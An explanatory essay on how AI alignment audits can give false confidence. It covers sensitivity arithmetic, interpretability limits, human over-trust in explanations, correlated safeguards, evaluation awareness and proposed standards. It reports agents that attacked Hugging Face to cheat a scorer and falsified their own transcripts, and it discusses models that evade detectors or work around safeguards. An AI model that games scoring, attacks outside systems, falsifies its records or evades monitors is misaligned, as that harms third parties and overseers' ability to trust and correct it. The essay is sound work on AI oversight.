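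METR, which evaluates the most capable AI models, worked entirely from records of what agents wrote and did when it investigated a larger incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an unauthorised message board.

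About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they were looking for a way to cheat the program that scored them. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, not to steal answers. The investigators could reconstruct this motive without interpretability because the agents discussed their plans at length in their reasoning and with one another.

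The transcripts had their own weaknesses. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they researched ways to falsify them. Some learned to make it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

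White-box methods wouldn't automatically solve either problem. Investigators usually obtain activations by rerunning the model on a saved transcript, so if someone has altered the transcript, the activations will be for the altered text. An NLA also writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing each token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts, and those in the Hugging Face incident were extremely long. Investigators could still use an NLA on a few important passages, once they had found them by other means. A probe needs far less compute for continuous monitoring, and OpenAI already uses activation probes as part of its own.

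## Why confidence can grow faster than the grounds for it

Trust in a model is justified when it is no greater than the evidence for the model's good behaviour supports. Audits are meant to produce justified trust, but they can also make people more confident than the results warrant, especially when an audit finds nothing wrong.

### How much a clean audit shows

Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned before they examine it. Their method wrongly flags 5% of good models, and they believe it flags 90% of misaligned ones. It doesn't flag this model. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model is misaligned anyway:

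P(misaligned, given a clean audit) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the prior chance of misalignment (0.10), s is the method's sensitivity (0.90) and f is its false positive rate (0.05). The chance that a model is misaligned and the method misses it is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. The chance that a model is aligned and passes is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. The chance that a model that passes is misaligned is therefore 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.855), or about 1.2%.

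If the method's true sensitivity is only 40%, the chance that a model is misaligned and passes rises to 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, and the probability that a passing model is misaligned becomes 0.06 / 0.915, or about 6.6%. The clean result still lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to 6.6%, but the model is more than five times as likely to be misaligned as the auditors think.

The false positive rate has little effect on this calculation. If it were 20% instead of 5%, a clean audit with 90% sensitivity would still lower the chance of misalignment to about 1.4%. Doubt about the sensitivity has a much larger effect. Auditors who thought 90% and 40% equally likely would expect to miss 35% of misaligned models on average. With a 5% false positive rate, they should put the chance of misalignment after a clean audit at about 3.9%.

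### Why sensitivity is hard to know

Investigators have few confirmed cases of misalignment that arose in ordinary training, so they mostly measure sensitivity on planted faults. Even if planted faults perfectly represented real ones, there are too few of them for a precise estimate. Anthropic's auditing agents, for example, found seven of ten planted behaviours. If those ten were a random sample of possible faults, the 95% confidence interval for the true sensitivity would run from about 35% to 93%, which includes both figures in the example above.

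A stricter goal requires many more cases. A method with a 5% false positive rate would need a sensitivity of about 99.1% for one clean audit to lower the chance of misalignment from 10% to 0.1%. Showing this sensitivity with 95% confidence would require the method to catch all of roughly 350 independent misaligned models. AuditBench has 56 models, which share only 14 behaviours.

Selective reporting makes the problem worse. Suppose investigators apply a method to 50 puzzling behaviours, get a convincing explanation for 10 of them, and publish those 10. Every published account may be accurate, but a reader who sees only the successes can't tell that the method failed 80% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting how often their circuit tracing gave satisfying insight.

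Corrections also arrive after the original result has become popular. In a July 2025 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Robert Wiblin said that later research had weakened or overturned several widely publicised interpretability results, and asked Neel Nanda for an example. Nanda chose a paper he still admires, from David Bau's group, which had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave train directions to Rome, which suggested that the edit had changed what the model knew. But if a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could also answer "Rome". The edit had apparently added a new association strong enough to override the old one without deleting it. This matters for safety because a developer might use a similar method on dangerous knowledge and believe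 it was gone when a determined user could fairly easily recover it.

A detector's sensitivity can also change after someone has measured it. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, notes that lie detectors have trouble with models trained to evade them, and a developer can train a model this way unintentionally. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are misaligned. A detector flags 90 of the 100, and the developer retrains every flagged model until it passes. If retraining fixes 45 of those 90 and teaches the other 45 to evade the detector, 55 misaligned models remain, including the 10 that the detector missed at first. All 1,000 models now pass and 5.5% of them are misaligned, but an auditor who relied on the original 90% sensitivity would estimate 1.2%.

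### How people respond to explanations

People have to interpret whatever a tool produces, and several experiments have tested how well they do this. The earlier experiments used systems much simpler than language models.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each received a model that predicted income from US census data and one of two widely used tools that chart how much each input contributes to a prediction. The researchers had built in six problems. For example, they set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income spike at that age. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, counting any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at 38, couldn't explain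 it, and decided that it made sense because the chart clearly showed it.

The six problems were a kind of planted fault, and these professionals detected about 42% of them. But everyone used a tool, so the study doesn't show whether the tools made people more confident.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw charts that the researchers had relabeled so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw correct charts, but they rated it about as ready for deployment. Few in either group mentioned any suspicions.

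*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) is a larger study of whether people are better at spotting a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them. Seeing a clear formula with two inputs helped people anticipate the model's predictions, but it didn't lead them to follow good predictions more closely.

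The model priced a few odd apartments far too high, such as one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Surprisingly, participants in the first two experiments who saw the model's formula were worse at correcting these mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted them from the apartment itself. The disadvantage didn't appear in the third experiment, where participants made their own estimate before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who got a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual.

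Also in 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system's recommendations, whether right or wrong (as recounted in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*). Researchers have since run similar experiments with language models.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people factual questions that most of a pilot group had got wrong. Each participant saw an answer from a fictional model, sometimes with a supporting paragraph, links to sources, or both. Palod and colleagues gave difficult science and maths problems to recent school leavers who knew the basics but mostly couldn't solve them. There were five groups of 25 people, and half of the AI's answers were wrong.

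| Experiment | What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Supporting explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
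| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the first experiment, explanations made people agree with the model more often in both cases. They also made people more confident in their final answers and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Among people who saw a wrong answer without sources, 65.3% wanted to ask a follow-up question when there was no explanation, compared with 27.6% when there was one. Sources helped people reject wrong answers, although participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time.

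Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures only partly support this. People who saw the reasoning accepted more correct answers than people who saw none, but they accepted wrong answers at almost the same rate. Each figure comes from about 100 judgements, so the benefit of showing both sides could also be due to chance.

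One language model solved the problems, and a different one wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards. Participants still rated those arguments as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They found them helpful 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning the first model had written.

Explanations sometimes do help people catch errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. They corrected 27.5% of its errors when they saw only its prediction and 47.5% when they also saw an explanation from a language model. Even with the explanation, they failed to correct more than half. The explanations probably helped because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can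 check each step. In the experiment with factual questions, most participants could check the explanation only by opening a source.

An auditor who reads a natural language autoencoder's description of an activation is in a similar position, because they cannot check the description against what the activation represents. None of these experiments tested alignment auditors. Auditors may be more careful than the public, but the data scientists in the experiments were professionals too.

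### The case for interpretability as one layer among several

Nanda used to think that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive AI can write whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its own thoughts. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) rejects this argument for holding black-box methods to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Existing tools miss things, and researchers have no known answers to check the results against. A capable model might even learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it. Proving that a model contains no mechanism for deception is also very hard, because nobody knows whether understanding 90% of the model would be enough, or 99.99%.

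To get around that last problem, one commenter proposed that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out anything that might be hidden in the rest. Another commenter replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. Nanda added that an SAE's reconstructions might carry over things researchers hadn't noticed, so running "only the understood part" might not exclude them.

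Nanda thinks that no method currently in prospect, white-box or black-box, is likely to be highly reliable against a system far more intelligent than people, and that developers should therefore combine many imperfect safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Interpretability can help even if it is no more accurate than the other safeguards, as long as it provides some signal and doesn't fail in all the same cases. Nanda told Wiblin in their interview that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful.

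A researcher who compared the field with neuroscience welcomed *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, and worried that people would become overconfident that interpretability catches everything and make decisions on that basis. Layers of safeguards can also make people overconfident if they assume that each one works independently of the others.

### When two checks fail together

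Suppose a behavioural test and a white-box test each miss 40% of misaligned models. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. But some faults are probably harder to find than others, whatever the method. Suppose half the misaligned models have crude faults, which each test misses 10% of the time, and half have subtle ones, which each test misses 70% of the time. Each test still misses 40% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, both tests miss 1% of the models with crude faults and 49% of those with subtle ones, or 25% of all misaligned models.

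If the prior probability of misalignment were 10% and the tests gave no false alarms, one clean result would lower that probability to about 4.3%. A second clean result would lower it further, to 2.7%, but auditors who assumed the tests were independent would calculate 1.7% and so overestimate the value of the second test.

That example assumes the tests share only the models they examine, but real tests often share inputs too. If no prompt triggers the bad behaviour, the model's answers and activations may both lack any sign of it. For example, one probe missed nearly all of the planted cloud-company model's denials when the model was talking to free users. Anthropic's white-box audits reuse the transcripts from its behavioural audits, so a situation missing from those transcripts is missing from both.

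Tests can also share an interpreter, such as an AI investigator that reads both the transcripts and the descriptions of the activations and may misunderstand both in the same way. A very capable misaligned model could make the tests fail together on purpose. When a commenter compared safeguards to extra pieces in a game of chess, Nanda replied that a superintelligence would know about the safeguards and could reason about how to deal with them.

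Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of method fail differently. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, probes had some early success where transcripts revealed nothing. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* gave a more general reason to expect a difference, which is that companies put far more training into making their models' outputs sound friendly than researchers put into the faults they plant in models. Asking a model about its goals may therefore work better in published experiments than on commercial models, whose internals may be more faithful than their outputs. Nanda agreed in principle but hoped that some black-box methods would still work despite this training. The advantage of examining internals would last only as long as developers didn't also train models against their internal detectors.

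Laboratories could measure the overlap directly by running both kinds of test on the same planted faults and publishing how many both missed. Separate sensitivity figures aren't enough, because if each test misses 40% of the faults, the share missed by both could be anywhere from zero to 40%.

### Overconfidence without internal evidence

Evaluators who avoid interpretability because it is unreliable can become overconfident too. Bayes' rule applies to behavioural tests in the same way, and their sensitivity is just as uncertain. If a misaligned model recognises every test and behaves well, it passes as often as an aligned model does, and a pass should leave the estimated chance of misalignment where it was, at 10%.

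Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, argue that training a model to behave well can leave unsafe internal processes in place, and that auditors therefore need causal evidence from inside it. They also worry about "explanation theater", compelling accounts of a model that fail under scrutiny and give auditors false confidence. The first point is a good reason to look inside a model, but it doesn't show that current tools can reveal what is there. The failed sanity checks described earlier suggest that people can easily mistake a persuasive account for a true one.

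Internal evidence has often reduced confidence. For example, the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave readers another reason to question the model's perfect behavioural score.

A method also doesn't need to be as good to find a problem as it does to rule one out. In the example at the start, an alarm would raise the chance of misalignment from 10% to 67% if the sensitivity were 90%, and to 47% if it were 40%. Auditors who were wrong about the sensitivity would misjudge an alarm far less than a clean result. The false positive rate matters more here, and investigators can estimate it on models they have good reason to think are sound. They can also follow up an alarm by other means, as Anthropic's researchers did when they searched the training data for the cause of Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian.

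## What a standard would require and what assessors and rules now ask for

In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* that evaluators test how well developers understand their models. He worried that a deceptive model could behave well in any test it recognised. A developer would therefore have to show that it understood its model well enough to notice if something were badly wrong, but could choose how to show this.

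A standard that required developers to explain their models would shift the burden of proof to them, because a company that couldn't do so would fail even if its model had never misbehaved. Evaluators would need a way to measure understanding, but they haven't agreed on one. They could ask the developer to predict what the model will do in new situations, or to find a fault that someone else has planted. Grading the explanations would be harder, since even a tiny network that computes XOR had tens of thousands of valid explanations.

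In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. If that assessment of current models is right, anyone designing an alignment test today has few real failures to base it on.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the company a goal that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". He compared this to an MRI. Developers would scan a model, fix any problems they found and scan it again. He thought formal versions of the scan would probably become a key part of how developers test and release the most capable models.

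In early December 2026, that deadline is either a few weeks or about a year away, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that the company is close to meeting the goal. In its best-known test with a planted objective, an investigator using natural language autoencoders and no training data succeeded in at most 15% of attempts. The goal was ambitious even by Amodei's own estimate, since he bet in the same essay on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

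Amodei also thought it was too early for governments to mandate such scans, because it wasn't clear what companies should have to do. In the essay, he recommended requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

### Three criteria for an interpretability claim

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability can serve as evaluation if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they link each criterion to a different use.

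A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could prove it wrong. Falsifiability matters most when a developer already knows about a failure and wants to repair its cause. A concept bottleneck model has to predict concepts that experts have named and then base its answer on them. In one project on knee X-rays, experts corrected the model's predictions of these concepts, and its assessments of arthritis improved significantly. Steering with SAE features is harder to test. A feature often affects several behaviours, works on one input but not on a similar one, and is one of several that seem to control the same behaviour. When an intervention fails, researchers can't easily tell whether they were wrong about the feature.

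Lee and colleagues call a method reproducible if it identifies the same mechanism across runs and the interpretation still holds on inputs unlike the ones that suggested it. An evaluator needs this when a model's answers look fine but may come from a faulty process. For example, researchers once tested language models by asking whether one sentence follows from another, and found that models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences, because the datasets contained giveaways. Later work showed that models trained on both sentences didn't necessarily rely on the giveaways. Accuracy on the original test couldn't show whether a model was relying on them.

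A predictive claim specifies what the model will do under conditions nobody has tried. Lee and colleagues think such a claim finally separates the two readings of the neuron in their translation example. Researchers might even predict a gender bias before anyone has observed it, by noticing that a model's representations of gender and profession overlap. But they would have to define "overlap" before seeing the bias, or they wouldn't have predicted it. The angle between two sets of directions and the distance between two clouds of activations are both reasonable measures, and they can predict different failures.

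Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the criteria, and none meets all three:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are judgements in a position paper, and under its demanding definition, "maybe" seems fairer than "yes" for probes. Two teams that train the same probe on the same data should get similar results, but deception probes vary greatly with their training instructions, and several have failed on unfamiliar kinds of deception. The table also leaves out natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic now uses in its audits.

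The criteria apply to individual claims, but an evaluator also needs to know how often a method is wrong. Suppose a team finds one fault in a model and misses nine others. The finding can meet all three criteria by being falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, even though the method has a sensitivity of only 10%.

### A specification with numbers

A workable standard could start with a single property, such as whether a model has a goal that it denies having when asked. The standard would have to state which situations it covers, because one probe detected these denials when a model with a planted goal was talking to enterprise customers but missed nearly all of the same denials to free users.

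Evaluation awareness shows how much the exact property being assessed matters. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to respond appropriately. All six models did worse in the tests, whereas people usually fear that models will behave better when tested. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

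Hsu and Arnesen then told an agent that it was being evaluated, which made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test, or an incorrect one, changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This may help explain why Claude Fable 5.2 took far fewer dishonest shortcuts when peralice told it that it was in a benchmark of agents' behaviour, since that sentence also gives a clue to what the benchmark measures. A white-box test of whether the model thinks it is being tested might therefore be accurate and still be little help in judging whether the behavioural results are valid. A test for what the model thinks the examiners want would be more useful.

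Assessors would also need enough access to carry out the procedure. For a white-box test, this means running the model on inputs of their choice, recording its activations and altering them. To check whether a simpler method does as well, they would need the model's next-token probabilities and written reasoning too. Assessors can do all this on the developer's machines, without a copy of the weights, provided they can confirm that they are testing the model in use.

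Access to the finished model may not be enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development than the final version outsiders usually test. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company before release, for instance by corrupting its successor's training. The standard should therefore name the training stages at which assessors run the test.

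To measure errors, assessors need reference models, some with a known fault and some without. The faulty models should come from several kinds of training, because AuditBench found that the same behaviour can be much easier or harder to detect depending on how researchers planted it. Some of the fault-free models should have odd but harmless habits, like the double negatives that interfered with probes in the UK AI Security Institute's game. Otherwise a method could succeed by flagging any model with unusual training. An outside body should keep part of the collection secret so that developers can't tune their methods to it.

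The number of reference models limits what anyone can conclude. If a method catches all n faults, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

If a method catches all 20 of 20 faults, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its sensitivity is 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%. A method with a true sensitivity of 86% would catch all 20 about one time in 20, so a perfect score is consistent with missing one fault in seven. If the method caught 19 of the 20, the lower bound would fall to about 78%. To show a sensitivity of at least 95%, it would have to catch 59 out of 59 faults, and to show at least 99%, 299 out of 299.

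These figures assume that the faults are independent. If each of AuditBench's 14 behaviours counts as only one independent case, a perfect score would give a lower bound of about 81%. By the same arithmetic, assessors would have to test 59 sound models without a false alarm to show that the false-alarm rate is below 5%.

A standard based on a small collection can also reject good methods. Suppose it admits only methods whose sensitivity has a lower bound of at least 85%, and the collection has 20 faults. A method must then catch all 20 to qualify, and one with a true sensitivity of 95% would do so only 36% of the time. A larger collection would make the rule better at both rejecting poor methods and admitting good ones, which is a reason to build it jointly.

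Different laboratories should then get similar results on the same models, and simple percentages can exaggerate how well they agree. Suppose two laboratories each flag ten of the same 100 models, and five of the flagged models are the same. They agree about 90 models, five that both flagged and 85 that both cleared. But if each had flagged ten models at random, they would have agreed about 82 on average. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

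κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raw agreement of 0.90 was high mainly because both laboratories cleared most models.

The standard also needs a threshold for flagging a model, and assessors have to fix it before they see the results. They should report errors at that threshold, because a probe can have a reasonable AUROC and still classify poorly there, as the Goldowsky-Dill probe did. The standard should specify what happens when a model is flagged, since more false alarms are acceptable if a flag triggers a closer investigation than if it stops a release.

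Every new model would then need a retest, and this requirement takes the most work because someone has to plant faults in each one. Pooling results across models would reduce the number of faults needed per model, but it is valid only if the method works equally well on all of them, and the reason for retesting is that it might not. If that condition held, and the method caught all 20 faults planted in each of three successive models, the pooled lower bound on its detection rate would be about 95%.

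### What rules and codes ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, refers to model internals more explicitly than most rules and codes now in force. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to giving evaluation teams adequate access to the most powerful models, and lists activations and gradients among the kinds of access that may be appropriate. Gradients measure how small changes inside a network would affect its output. The chapter's example evaluations are mostly behavioural, such as benchmarks, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and simulations. The code gives assessors a text to cite when they ask for activations, but it doesn't set an error rate that white-box tests must meet.

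The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, has no legal force. It warns that testing models before release has become harder because models now distinguish tests from real use more often. This strengthens the case for trying white-box methods, but it isn't evidence that they work.

In the United States, the main commitments are voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, which is awkward because the companies have to choose their auditors a month earlier. "Internal controls" presumably means a company's own procedures, and neither deadline requires examining a model's activations.

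The deadlines put into practice the White House Accord, which the companies signed in September. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI presents its new programme of outside assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord.

### How OpenAI measures alignment

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, divides the company's measurements into three groups. Fixed tests measure known risks. Monitoring shows how models behave during training, in use inside the company, and in simulations of public release. In adversarial audits, investigators try to make a model misbehave. Interpretability isn't one of the three groups, whereas Anthropic reports a white-box score for each new model.

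OpenAI uses model internals for monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated layers. Activation probes come first, then a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an investigating agent, and a broader automated investigation, after which people respond.

OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which serve much the same purpose as reference models. If the company published how often the probes caught these cases and how often they raised false alarms on ordinary work, outsiders would have two of the numbers a standard needs. They would also need to know how many cases the probes caught that the reviewing model would have missed, because a first layer that uses little compute can be worth having even if it adds no information.

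### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In November 2026 OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described outside assessments mainly as a way to check claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. The new assessments also cover training and the company's own use of its models.

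Only Goodfire's assignment is explicitly about interpretability. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that Goodfire will embed interpretability researchers and use its own platform to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. OpenAI tailors assessors' access to each assessment, and this access can include versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and conversations with staff. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer, but Goodfire will also publish what it learns "as the collaboration progresses".

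This may well be useful, because a company that finds a fault during training can fix it before anyone outside is at risk, and Goodfire will be able to study models that outsiders rarely see. But it is different from giving the public an independent assessment, and Mowshowitz says it looks a lot like contract work.

Goodfire's business ties also matter. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned the acquisition down because it thought it could do more good independently. Goodfire also has financial backing from Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI. These ties could bias Goodfire for or against OpenAI, but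 they don't show that its findings will be biased. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but readers of a favourable report would still want evidence they could check themselves.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has an assignment closer to an audit. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks at the company from early December, reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviours such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They will have privileged access to a handful of models, including at least one OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected evaluations, many transcripts and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. The published terms don't mention activations or weights, although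 Transluce can use some of its own tools and ask for more access.

Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and has to approve the staff. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI hasn't released. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also disclose which access requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, and document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

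AEF-1 is a useful precedent because it gives assessors a common way to report the conditions they worked under, but it wouldn't show how often their methods fail.

The other two assessments concentrate on how models behave in training and use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by a team of six, who will investigate whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them. One question, which white-box methods could help answer, is whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo will publish two reports. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can't demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.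 METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.

Altman promised in September that assessors would have the same access as employees, but OpenAI has given them less. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that, and Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, and hopes it will lead to something closer to the original pledge.

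More access wouldn't solve every problem with evaluation. Brookings, an American think tank, titled its 2026 article on such arrangements *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. An assessor who had every activation in a model but used a detector of unknown sensitivity could still conclude little from a test that found no problem.

### Whether to write a standard now

Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI, although Barez is also one of Lee's co-authors, so the two sources aren't independent. In July, FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, gathered nearly 200 people from companies, universities and governments. Its summary, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), concludes that AI safety needs reliable measurements and enforceable standards. It also lists shortcomings of current instruments, including interpretations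 that assume the wrong structure and probes that models learn to evade. That list could reasonably be a reason to write a standard or to wait.

The best argument for starting now is that the numbers companies already publish can't be compared. Anthropic's 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's 9.6% for GPT-6 Astra both concern evaluation awareness, but they don't show which model is more aware of tests, because the companies used different tasks and counted differently. OpenAI counted only what the model wrote, while Anthropic required a link to a decision. Running a shared procedure on both models would let readers compare them.

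A standard would also strengthen outsiders' requests for access. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If an accepted procedure required activations from particular layers, readers would know that a company that refused to provide them hadn't completed the test. Without a standard, each assessor negotiates its own terms, and one that asks for a lot may worry that the company will choose another assessor. The companies in the White House Accord are hiring auditors this month, so whatever those auditors do first could become the default.

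The most serious objection is that a standard might preserve a method that should be replaced. A standard written in early 2024 would quite likely have relied on sparse autoencoders, and perhaps on their reconstruction scores. Within about a year, Google DeepMind had deprioritized that research. Auditors who had bought the tools and trained their staff would have had reasons to keep using them. Amodei doubts mandates for much the same reason.

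A standard can avoid most of this by specifying results and leaving the method open, as Hubinger's proposal did. It would state how many reference faults a method must catch and how many false alarms it may raise. A probe, a natural language autoencoder or a black-box method could qualify. In one set of experiments on models trained to lie, asking a model whether it had been truthful worked as well as reading its activations. Where that is the case, assessors should be free to use the simpler method.

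That answer moves the problem to the reference models. The people who choose which faults to plant in them also decide what the standard treats as misalignment, and planted faults may not resemble real ones. Replacing part of the collection of models every year would help, especially if assessors added faults from real incidents, but the collection would still cover only faults that someone had identified.

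Box-ticking is another danger. A company might run the required test, publish the pass and investigate no further, or keep adjusting a model until the detector stops flagging it. Secret reference models don't prevent the second problem, because the company is changing the model under test, not the method. The standard would have to forbid training against the detector and make companies disclose how many versions of a model they tested before one passed. Enforcing these rules would require access to training records. OpenAI is giving some of its embedded assessors that access, but this isn't yet normal.

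Building reference collections would also occupy skilled people who could be improving the methods, but researchers need known faults to find out whether their methods have improved. AuditBench and the FIBS transcripts have served that purpose without any regulator asking for them.

These objections apply much more strongly to a pass mark than to a reporting rule. Companies could agree now to name the property they tested, describe the access they gave, and publish results on shared reference models, with intervals and every failed attempt. That would extend the disclosure Amodei recommended in 2025, and a change in methods would do little harm because the next report would describe the new ones. A pass mark for release needs more support because it assumes that a method's record on planted faults predicts its performance on faults nobody planted.
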